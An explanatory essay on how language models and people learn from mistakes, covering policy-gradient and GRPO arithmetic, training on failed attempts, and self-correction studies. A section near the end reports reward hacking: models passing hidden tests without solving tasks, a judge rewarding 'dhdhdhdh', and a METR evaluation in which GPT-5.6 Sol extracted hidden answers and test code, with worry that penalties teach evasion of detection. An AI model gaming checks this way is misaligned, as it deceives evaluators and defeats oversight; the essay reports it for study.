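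In simulations, this method often learned from fewer examples than backpropagation and disturbed less of what the network had already learned. It also reproduced several published results on human and animal learning. These results are indirect evidence that brains use the method, since nobody has yet recorded a cortex carrying it out. Engineers train models with backpropagation, but the idea that brains also use it is still a hypothesis with serious competitors.

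### What people do with a mistake they recognise

A rat in a conditioning experiment doesn't need to know it made a mistake to learn from it. People often know when they have made a mistake, and what they know about it affects what they learn.

The psychologist Janet Metcalfe concluded in a 2017 review, *Learning from Errors*, that making errors usually helps people learn if someone corrects them afterwards. In some of the experiments she reviewed, participants saw a word such as "whale" and guessed its partner in a list. They nearly always guessed wrong, then saw the right answer, "mammal". On a later test they did better than people who had spent the whole time studying the correct pair. The benefit disappeared when the two words were unrelated in meaning, which suggests that a wrong guess helps by bringing related knowledge to mind. A language model in pretraining doesn't guess in this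 sense, because the software never has to pick a token.

Metcalfe and Brady Butterfield had earlier found that people are especially good at correcting errors they were sure about. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, saw the correct answers and later retook the test. Someone certain that Sydney was the capital of Australia was more likely to answer Canberra the second time than someone who had only guessed it. They called this the hypercorrection effect. It surprised many psychologists, who would have expected strongly held beliefs to be harder to change.

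The formulas seem to predict this effect, since a larger gap brings a larger correction, but the size of the gap is only part of the explanation for people. In a follow-up experiment, participants often missed a faint tone played while they read the correction to a confident error, apparently because the correction had taken up their attention. People also tend to be confident about subjects they know well, so the right answer may already be familiar and easy to connect to other things they know.

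The correction doesn't always last. Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh found in 2011 that hypercorrection was still present after a week, but that people who had forgotten the right answer by then were especially likely to return to an error they had once been sure of. People can also reject a correction. A reader who sees a web page that dates the first Moon landing to 1968 may assume the year is a misprint or learn to distrust the website, whereas a model trained on that page gets an especially large update if it is confident of 1969.

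People can learn less from failure than from success, even when both give them the same information. Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach tested this in five studies with 1,674 participants, published in 2019. Each question had only two possible answers, so being told "wrong" revealed the right answer just as being told "right" did. On a later test, participants had still learned less from failure than from success, even when they could earn money by learning. The gap disappeared when they watched somebody else succeed or fail, which supports the researchers' explanation that failure hurts people's self-regard and makes them stop paying attention.

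This doesn't contradict the work on hypercorrection, which compares confident errors with hesitant ones rather than failure with success. Metcalfe's participants also saw the correct answer, while those of Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach had to infer it from the word "wrong". The tests were short and unimportant to the people who took them, so a pilot who has survived a near miss may behave differently. Still, a training program does differ from people here, because the size of a gradient update doesn't depend on pride.

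So people sometimes fail to use corrections that a training program would apply in full. When they do take in a correction, they can use it in ways that the update formulas don't describe. A student who has misplaced a decimal point can find the step where it happened, recognise the same mistake in last week's homework and decide to check for it from now on. Metcalfe's review particularly emphasises feedback that goes over the reasoning behind a mistake. A gradient update may also improve a model's answers to related questions, because the same weights help produce many of them, but the calculation doesn't include a diagnosis of what went wrong.

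### How much data, and at what cost to old skills

People learn from far less language than models do. A child has typically heard or read no more than about 100 million words by age 13. Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens, which is roughly 40,000 times as many words, after allowing for words that take up more than one token.

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual research competition to train the best language model on about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The organisers test grammar partly with pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", where the model should give the correct one the higher probability. In 2025 they also limited training to ten passes through the text and added a category in which a small model could get feedback from a larger one. The best results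 came mostly from new model designs and training objectives, and some entries beat the best methods of earlier years. The amount of text a model needs therefore depends partly on how engineers build and train it. But ten passes through 100 million words is still a billion words of reading, and these small models can't do many of the things a 13-year-old can.

The comparison is imperfect because a child sees, touches and acts as well as listens, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a large model covers more languages and subjects than any person. Still, anyone who explained human learning by the update rule alone would have to account for a gap this large.

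Training can also destroy what a model has already learned. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to the digits from 1 to 9. When they then trained it to add two, it lost the ability to add one well before it had mastered the new sums. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the loss covers only the examples in use at the time, so nothing in it protects the weights that earlier answers depend on.

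People also forget, but less drastically. In a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood, participants learned a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same first words and new partners. After twenty rounds on the second list, they could still recall about half of the first. When McCloskey and Cohen trained neural networks on a similar task, recall of the first list fell to almost nothing.

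Large models still have this problem. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues gave Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, further training in programming and in mathematics, and it got worse at unrelated tests of common sense. It lost less of this ability when they left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small set of additional ones, but it usually also learned less of the new material.

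One theory is that people do better because the brain has two systems that learn at different speeds. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and then replays them to the cortex a little at a time, mixed with older memories. The cortex can then change slowly without overwriting what it holds. Developers do something similar when they mix some of the old training text in with the new, but they have to decide which old abilities to protect and find examples of them.

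## What does a model take from its own failed attempts?

Reinforcement learning is the part of training that best fits the phrase "learning from one's mistakes", because the weights change after the model's own attempts fail. But the change is cruder than the phrase suggests, and it depends on the model's other attempts at the same problem as well as the failed one.

### From a score to a change in the weights

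For example, a model might be given the problem 17 × 24, whose answer is 408. The software runs the model on the problem several times, and the attempts differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A checking program then gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is 408 and 0 if it isn't.

Developers want the average reward to rise, but the reward comes from a program outside the model, so backpropagation can't trace it to the weights. The usual way round this is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses actions, which here are tokens). Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, give the standard formula, which in words is:

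slope of the average reward = average over attempts of (reward × slope of the attempt's log probability)

The log probability of an attempt is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so backpropagation can compute its gradient, as it does in pretraining. The training program treats the model's own attempt as a text to match and multiplies the update by the reward. An attempt with a reward of 1 then works like a demonstration, and one with a reward of 0 changes nothing. If the multiplier is negative, the update makes the attempt less probable.

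A backwards update carries less information than a forward one. Suppose again that a model gives "right" a probability of 0.70, "around" 0.20 and "back" 0.10, and that it picked "right" in an attempt that failed. One step of size 1 against "right" changes these probabilities to 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. "Around" gains more than "back" only because it was more probable to begin with. When the training text had "back", a step of the same size raised the probability of "back" from 0.10 to 0.32.

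### Eight attempts at one problem

With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula never pushes against a failure. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second model to make this estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second model and uses the average reward of several attempts at the same problem:

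value of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The program then makes every token of the right attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these values.

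| Right attempts out of eight | Value of a right attempt | Value of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The same failed attempt gets −0.38 if it is one of seven failures and −2.65 if it is the only one. A rare failure on a problem that the model usually solves therefore brings the strongest correction. This resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which subtracts what the animal expected from what happened. But the "expectation" in GRPO is an average that the training program calculates after the attempts are over, and the model need not have predicted anything.

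Developers also limit how much one batch of attempts can change the model. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the program stopped adjusting a token's probability once it had changed by 20% in the intended direction.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, so every value is zero and the weights don't change. The model therefore doesn't learn to rule out the wrong answers it tried, as a student might. The weights also stay the same if all eight succeed, but that matters less. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on mathematics with 16 attempts per problem. Early in training, nearly 45% of the groups contained no right answer, and about 35% still had none at the end.

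One response is to leave such groups out. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO used in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. This makes the update cleaner, but the model still learns nothing from the failures in the discarded groups.

Feng and colleagues tried to recover something. They started from a different task, training a model to tell right answers from wrong ones, and showed that its gradient contains a term for wrong answers that the policy gradient leaves out. The term acts as a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in the wrong answer. As a measure of confidence they used the average probability of the attempt's tokens (strictly, the geometric mean). In a group where everything failed, the penalty is:

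penalty = (1 ÷ number of attempts) × confidence ÷ (2 × highest confidence in the group − confidence)

Suppose all eight attempts are wrong, one with a confidence of 0.9 and seven with 0.6. The first gets a penalty of 0.125 and the others 0.0625 each. After the program subtracts the group's mean, the first has a value of −0.055 and the others +0.008. The program then makes the other seven slightly more probable, even though they are wrong, because their confidence was lower. These values are much smaller than the −0.58 of an ordinary failure, and Feng and colleagues reduced them further by giving such groups a quarter of the normal weight.

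The method improved results slightly. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the share that Llama solved in a single attempt rose from 54.1% with plain GRPO to 56.6%, and the share for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights rose from 67.1% to 68.6%. These figures are averages of two training runs. In a separate run, changing only the all-failed groups produced 1.3 percentage points of the 1.8-point gain. This suggests that all-failed groups are useful for training, though the evidence covers only two small models and one subject.

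The extra penalty for confident errors resembles the hypercorrection effect, but the people in those experiments saw the right answer afterwards. Here the update contains no information about the right answer and only shifts the model towards outputs it was less likely to write. Other researchers have addressed this by sampling more attempts at hard problems, in the hope that one succeeds and can be compared with the failures, or by using a baseline that isn't zero when the whole group fails.

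### One score for thousands of tokens

Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 418. The first two steps are correct and the last is wrong. If two of eight attempts are right, GRPO gives all three steps in this one the same advantage, −0.58. Working out which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem, and GRPO does not address it within an attempt.

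It relies on averages instead. Suppose "17 × 20 = 340" is the first line of both right attempts and of four of the six wrong ones. Ignoring differences in length, the pushes on that line add up to 2 × 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about +1.2, so training makes this correct step more probable. But if one of the right attempts had taken another route (17 × 25 = 425, less 17) and all six wrong ones had begun with 17 × 20 = 340, the sum would be 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about −1.7, and training would make the same correct step less probable.

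Training on a failed attempt has less effect on tokens to which the model gave a probability near 1. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 1% of the attempt's value, while a token with a probability of 0.5 gets 50%. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) note in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that this helps protect grammar and other basic knowledge when they appear in a wrong answer.

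Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, criticized training that rewards only the final result in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He gave the example of a model that makes a hundred attempts at a problem and succeeds in three. Training then makes every token of those three more probable, including any wrong turns on the way to the answer. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields a single number, which is then applied to all of it. He said a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and would go back over a solution to see which parts had gone well.

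The arithmetic above shows that Karpathy is right about a single attempt. His complaint applies less to the average over many attempts, where most of the noise cancels out, although averaging takes a lot of computing. He also conceded that reinforcement learning is better than what came before it and can find solutions that no person has demonstrated.

Patel asked why developers don't score each step, but they have tried it. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions as right or wrong, and trained a model to predict the labels. When this model picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem, it chose a correct one for 78% of the problems, against 72% for a model trained only on final answers. The experiment did not test how well the scores work as a reward.

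Labels on this scale are expensive, so developers have used language models to judge partial solutions. Karpathy objects that a judge with billions of weights has weak spots, and that training against it for long enough will expose them. He recalled a run in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge rated as certainly correct. Developers can add that string to the judge's training as an example of a wrong answer, but the retrained judge will have other weak spots. His evidence is anecdotal, and he granted that weak spots may become harder to find with each round. PPO is a partial alternative because its second model estimates the expected reward at every token, so the value can vary within an attempt.

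Written feedback is another way to address the complaint. A comment such as "the sum in the last line is ten too high" gives the location and size of an error, which a single score can't. In 2022 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had people write comments on a language model's summaries. The model revised the summaries with the comments in its input, software selected the revision that best matched each comment, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected revisions. They reported that a hundred comments were enough to bring a version of GPT-3 to roughly human level at the task. The model trains only on the improved text, as it would on any demonstration, and not on the comment that helped produce it. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reviews a similar practice, in which developers fine-tune on wrong solutions that someone has corrected or marked. Karpathy expected progress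 from methods that include some kind of review, but as of October 2025 he had not seen anyone show convincingly that one worked at the scale of a leading laboratory. He added that these laboratories publish little.

### Training on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues studied the effects of a model's failed and successful attempts separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, on 7,500 problems with eight attempts at each. They updated one version only on right attempts, with a value of +1, and another only on wrong attempts, with a value of −1. They compared both with versions trained using ordinary GRPO and PPO.

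The table gives two measures of success, both as percentages, for MATH and for AIME 2025, a harder set of competition problems. Accuracy in one attempt shows how reliable a model is, and the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts shows how many are within its ability.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
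| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Wrong attempts, plus right ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on failures produced nearly all of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy, and the model could still solve as many MATH problems within 256 attempts as it could before training. Training only on successes reduced the range of problems it could solve. The AIME results for 256 attempts are weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is just two problems.

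This happens because updates on successes and failures move probability differently. An update on a success raises the probability of the tokens in one route and lowers everything else, including other routes that would also have worked. Repeated often enough, this concentrates the model's probability on a few solutions. An update on a failure lowers the probability of one route and spreads it among the rest, with more going to those that were already likely. These updates also stop when the failures stop, as they do in Rosenblatt's perceptron. But the perceptron has only two possible answers, so if one is wrong, the other must be right. A language model's failure rules out only one of an enormous number of routes, so the update can only be as good as the probabilities the model already assigns to the others.

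A second experiment shows that dependence clearly. Qwen3-4B can answer directly or reason at length first, and with reasoning it solves 94.5% of MATH in one attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with the reasoning mode switched off. Training on failures alone brought its score to 94.0%, while training on successes alone brought no improvement. The model already had the ability, and suppressing its failures was enough to bring it out with the reasoning mode off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such training refines what a model knows and doesn't introduce new behaviour.

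Someone still has to know the right answers, because the checking program needs them to identify the failures. After a few hundred updates on failures alone, performance fell noticeably, but adding the successes back at a tenth of their weight prevented this.

A more serious worry is that the results may depend on the choice of model. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by about 21 percentage points on a set of MATH problems when trained with random rewards, compared with about 29 points with correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Some of the improvement in single attempts may therefore come from almost any reinforcement learning on this model, regardless of what its failures contain. The comparison between right-only and wrong-only training is safer because both started from the same weights, but it needs to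 be repeated on models from other developers.

Most training uses successes and failures together, and there the failures seem to have a different effect. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (first posted December 2025, extended 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues collected the answers that a model gave at the end of training. For copies of the model saved earlier in training, they calculated whether the next update would have made those final answers more or less probable. Because gradients add up, they could do this separately for the part of the update that encourages successful answers and the part that discourages failed ones.

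In a method that trains only on unwanted answers, discouraging those answers kept moving the model towards its final answers, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues. In PPO and GRPO, discouraging failures pushed the model away from its final answers, roughly balancing the pull towards them from successes. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that failures keep the model trying alternatives.

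Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, showed a third pattern. On prompts like those in training, the better answers almost entirely determined the direction in which the model changed. On prompts from a different collection, the better answers determined the direction early in training and the worse ones did later. When Wang and colleagues removed whichever answers were pushing against that direction at the time, the finished model did worse, so those answers were useful too.

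The final answers only reflect where training stopped, so pushing the model away from them could make it better or worse. Still, the analysis is a good reason not to assume that a result from training on failures alone applies to GRPO as developers normally run it. Failures determine where the model ends up when it trains on nothing else, but in normal GRPO they mainly keep it from converging too early.

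### Who decides what counts as a failure?

In all these methods, a failure is whatever the scorer marks as one. The scorer marked the "dhdhdhdh" solutions as successes, so training made them more probable, just as it would have done for a real proof.

Programming tasks have the same problem in a less absurd form. Suppose a scorer runs hidden tests on eight attempts by a model. One solves the task, one finds the tests and writes code that passes them without solving the task, and six fail. Both passing attempts get +1.73. If the scorer detects the trick, the real solution gets +2.65 and the trick gets −0.38. The same eight attempts therefore push the model toward the trick in the first case and away from it in the second. Engineers call the first outcome reward hacking, a term that suggests the model did something wrong, although the training did exactly what the scorer specified.

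The definition can matter a lot, as became clear in June 2026 when METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was evaluating a finished model, so the scores did not change any weights, but the same question arose in scoring. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time.

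METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it made trial submissions containing code that revealed the hidden tests.

If METR counted these attempts as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon was 11.3 hours. If it counted them as successes, the time horizon was over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the result depends partly on choices made by the people who wrote them.

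A developer who trained a model on such tasks would have to choose one of these rules. Counting cheating as failure is clearly the better rule, but the scorer can only penalise the cheating it detects. Undetected cheating still gets a positive value, so the penalty can make a model better at hiding what it does as well as more honest. METR says that if later models show far fewer signs of misconduct, the reason could be that they have learned to evade detection. It therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalise the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, because that would push the model to leave its intentions out of the text.

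## Can a model learn from examples of mistakes and repair its own?

Next-token prediction makes everything in the training text more probable, including mistakes, so developers usually filter out wrong solutions before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can make a failed attempt less probable.

Filtering also removes any examples of recovering from a mistake. Ordinary text already has few of these, because writers who notice an error usually delete it before publishing. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model does better if its pretraining text contains mistakes and their corrections.

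### Mistakes followed by retractions

A program generated the problems, so it could also generate steps that were certain to be wrong. A typical problem asks how many backpacks a school has, which depends on how many film studios it has and what each studio contains. The arithmetic is easy because every result wraps around at 23, as hours do at 12, so 17 + 13 gives 7. The main mistake is starting on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on.

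Ye and colleagues trained small models, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. After pretraining on error-free solutions, a model solved 78% of the 23-operation problems.

For other models, the program inserted mistakes into the training solutions. Before each step, with a fixed probability, it named a quantity that couldn't be computed yet and followed it with a special token meaning "go back". The solution then continued with the right step, or with another retracted mistake. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with mistakes in their solutions trained on fewer problems.

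The full version of *Physics of Language Models* also tests two simpler ways to create mistakes, for when no program can supply real ones. The first copies a later step of the correct solution to an earlier position and retracts it. The second picks any quantity in the problem that the solution hasn't used yet. The table gives the percentage of 23-operation problems solved.

| Chance of a mistake before each step | Real mistakes | A later step, moved forward | Any unused quantity |
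|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 90.1 | 81.6 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 91.0 | 87.1 |
| 50% | 93.6 | 61.1 | 83.2 |

Real mistakes raised accuracy from 78% to 94%, and artificial ones raised it to 91%. Each figure is the best of two training runs and two ways of choosing tokens, so small differences mean little, but the fall to 61% is too large to dismiss. A step moved forward is often one the model could already have computed, so at a rate of 50% the training text probably contains too many retractions of good steps.

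### Why didn't the models make more mistakes?

At an error rate of 20%, a correct step still comes next 80% of the time. Even at 50%, each correct step can be more likely than any single wrong one, because the mistakes are spread over many possibilities. If there are two correct next steps and eight wrong ones, a model that matches the training text gives each correct step a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. In the tests, the software took the most probable token or searched among a few likely continuations, so it usually chose a correct step. If it had picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same model should have started a wrong step about half the time.

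The training text also follows every inserted mistake immediately with a retraction, so the model learns to give a retraction a high probability after a wrong step. Models trained on text with a 20% mistake rate retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, and those trained at a 50% rate retracted two to four. Ye and colleagues found that leaving the wrong steps out of the loss, so that the model trained only on the retractions and the correct steps, made little difference to accuracy.

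The model had to see the mistakes during pretraining, however. The researchers also took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on retracted mistakes, keeping its original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. It reached 83% accuracy at best, according to the slides for *Physics of Language Models*, and got worse when there were very few additional weights. Updating all the weights worked much better, but took as much text as the original pretraining. These are small models trained on a single kind of puzzle, and the researchers don't claim that their data would directly improve a commercial model.

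### Signs of an error inside the model

Detecting a mistake took far less training than correcting it. Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's intermediate numbers, to tell whether the quantity the model had just named could be computed yet. The probe was right 99% of the time, even though the model had been trained only on correct solutions. In the rarer cases where the model had just made a mistake, the probe detected it about 60% of the time.

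A model can have evidence of its mistake after naming the wrong quantity, because its calculation changes once the name is in the text. Before that, it has to select from many quantities. Afterwards, its calculation can focus on the named quantity and what that depends on. The researchers call this state "regretful", but the probe shows only that information about the mistake is present in the model. It doesn't show that the model feels anything, or that the information affects what it writes next.

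They then set up the software so that whenever the probe signalled a mistake, it returned to the end of the previous sentence and let the model try again, up to ten times. Accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector raised it to about 85%, still well below the 94% achieved by pretraining on retracted mistakes. Finding a mistake helps only if the model can then produce a better step, and here the model had to rely on chance to do so.

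### Training on reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

Tian, Ma and colleagues left out the corrections in *Learning from Mistakes* (January 2026). They had the model Qwen3-8B write solutions to mathematics problems and sorted them by whether the final answer matched the reference answer. They then fine-tuned copies of other models on only the right solutions or only the wrong ones, training each copy to imitate the solutions it was given. The table gives scores for three of their five models on mathematics (the average of four tests) and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

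| Model | Test | Before | Right solutions only | Wrong solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 41.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 55.8 | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Mathematics | 39.3 | 68.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MMLU | 64.7 | 73.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 1.1 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 66.5 | 42.0 | 62.1 |

Training on wrong solutions usually gave slightly worse results in mathematics than training on correct ones, and much better results on other tasks. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's MMLU score, but wrong solutions lowered it less.

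Tian and colleagues point out that a solution with a wrong final answer often contains many sound steps. They also argue that wrong solutions are more varied than right ones, so the loss falls more slowly and the model is less likely to pick up habits that only suit mathematics. Consistent with this, they found that training on wrong solutions left the models' token choices more spread out, which helps when a problem needs an unfamiliar approach.

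But many of the "wrong" solutions may not have been wrong. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label the errors, and it put 2,599 of 3,660 mathematics solutions in a category called "Evaluation System". The name suggests a problem with how the answer was checked, not with the reasoning. When the researchers trained on MMLU questions instead, where only 23% of the errors had this label, training on wrong solutions had a much smaller advantage on other subjects, and no advantage on mathematics for the two largest models. The experiment is good evidence against discarding every solution that fails an answer check, but weaker evidence that models learn something useful from the errors themselves.

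### Plausible errors and crude ones

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, a paper from February 2026, uses wrong solutions in the opposite way, training the model to move away from them. The method first uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write convincing wrong solutions. A well-formed solution with a wrong final answer earns the highest reward, plus a bonus if a reward model and a second judge rate its reasoning highly. In one example, the reward model scored such a solution 3.34, a correct one 3.21, and an ordinary wrong one −3.13.

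The researchers then paired these solutions with correct ones and trained other models on the pairs by direct preference optimisation. Qwen2.5 7B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, improved by an average of 2.03% over seven tests. The researchers also compared other ways of using wrong solutions, including the one from *Learning from Mistakes*, but only this method improved on reinforcement learning alone for all three models they tried.

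The preference formula helps explain why a model learns less from crude errors. The strength of each update is one minus the probability the formula assigns to the better answer beating the worse one. It starts at 0.5 for every pair. If the wrong answer is badly formatted or stops halfway, the model can soon separate the two by that feature alone, and once the probability reaches 95%, the strength has fallen to 0.05. If both answers look equally competent, the model has to separate them by the step where the reasoning goes wrong. However, a gain of about 2% is modest, given that the method requires training a second model to produce errors.

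### Repair within one answer

Suppose a chatbot writes 17 × 24 = 418. To repair this, it has to detect that something is wrong and then replace 418 with 408. Neither step changes the weights, so it is just as likely to write 418 the next time someone asks.

In 2023 many researchers hoped that a model could improve its answers just by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

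Earlier studies had reported gains because their software used the correct answers to decide when to stop asking for revisions. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. The software allowed a change only if the current answer was wrong, so a review could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without that help, GPT-3.5 changed right mathematics answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The models could produce alternative answers but couldn't judge when one was needed. Asking for a review may also have encouraged them to change their answers, since it suggests that something is wrong.

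Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried to train this judgement in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6% of a set of competition problems at the first attempt and 41.4% after being asked to correct itself. It changed 4.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections was not enough. One version gained 1.8 percentage points between attempts. When the researchers added examples in which a right answer stayed the same, that model stopped changing its answers. The examples also came from the original model, so training on them made a model better at fixing the original's mistakes but worse at fixing its own new ones.

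Their method, called SCoRe, therefore trains the model on corrections it produces during training. The first stage rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model, so there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. After this training, second attempts were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than first ones. The model changed only 1.4% of answers from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, so most of the progress came from leaving right answers alone.

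### The word "Wait"

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to fix their mistakes because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. If it can correct "1 + 1 = 3" when the user writes it, it has the knowledge to correct the same line in its own reply. He measured the difference as:

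blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time in the second case but 28% in the first has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without changing any weights.

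Tsui traces the problem to the demonstrations used in fine-tuning. In several popular collections, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that often introduce corrections. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. When given an error in their own reply, several reasoning models most often continue with one of these words. Developers have thus made self-correction routine in newer models, a large change from the models that Huang and colleagues tested. However, these words alone don't prove that anything was wrong, since a model can also write "wait" after a correct step.

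Fine-tuning a small set of additional weights on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced a model's blind spot by 76%. This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who gained little from the same kind of fine-tuning. The results probably differ because their models were pretrained on data without mistakes, whereas Tsui's was pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text and could already correct other people's errors. Fine-tuning only had to extend that ability to the model's own replies.

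The blind spot also explains only part of the difficulty models have correcting real mistakes. Tsui planted the errors in his main test. When he instead took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Many of the rest may be mistakes that the models didn't have the knowledge to fix.

Developers can use a response in which a model corrected its own mistake in later training, but that response still contains the mistake. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer would therefore make both the mistake and the correction more probable.

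## Does a model in use learn from being corrected?

Suppose a user asks a programming assistant for code to read dates from a company's files, and the code treats 03/04 as 4 March. The user points out that the company puts the day first, and the assistant rewrites the code to read it as 3 April. The assistant will probably keep putting the day first for the rest of the conversation. If the user makes a similar request in a new conversation, the code may well read 03/04 as 4 March again. The correction doesn't affect the code other users get.

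The weights did not change during the conversation, because developers normally freeze them before testing and releasing a model, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains. The second version of the code was better because the input now included the user's correction. A new conversation starts without that correction.

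### Four ways for a correction to persist

| Route | What changes | Effect on the same user's later conversations | Effect on other users | Use in leading chatbots in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current input | The text the model reads | None | None | Universal |
| Saved notes | Text that software stores and feeds back in | Yes, if the software retrieves the note | Usually none | Common |
| Later retraining | The weights of a new version | Possible, after a delay | Possible, after a delay | Common |
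| Weight changes during use | The weights of the running model | Yes | Yes, if they share those weights | No known case |

In February 2024, OpenAI announced a ChatGPT feature for saving notes, called "memory", and said users could ask ChatGPT what it remembered and tell it to forget things. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, reads a file of instructions at the start of each session, and a team could write in that file that dates should put the day first. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a chatbot recalling a user's name is looking up information in its input, and that its weights stay the same.

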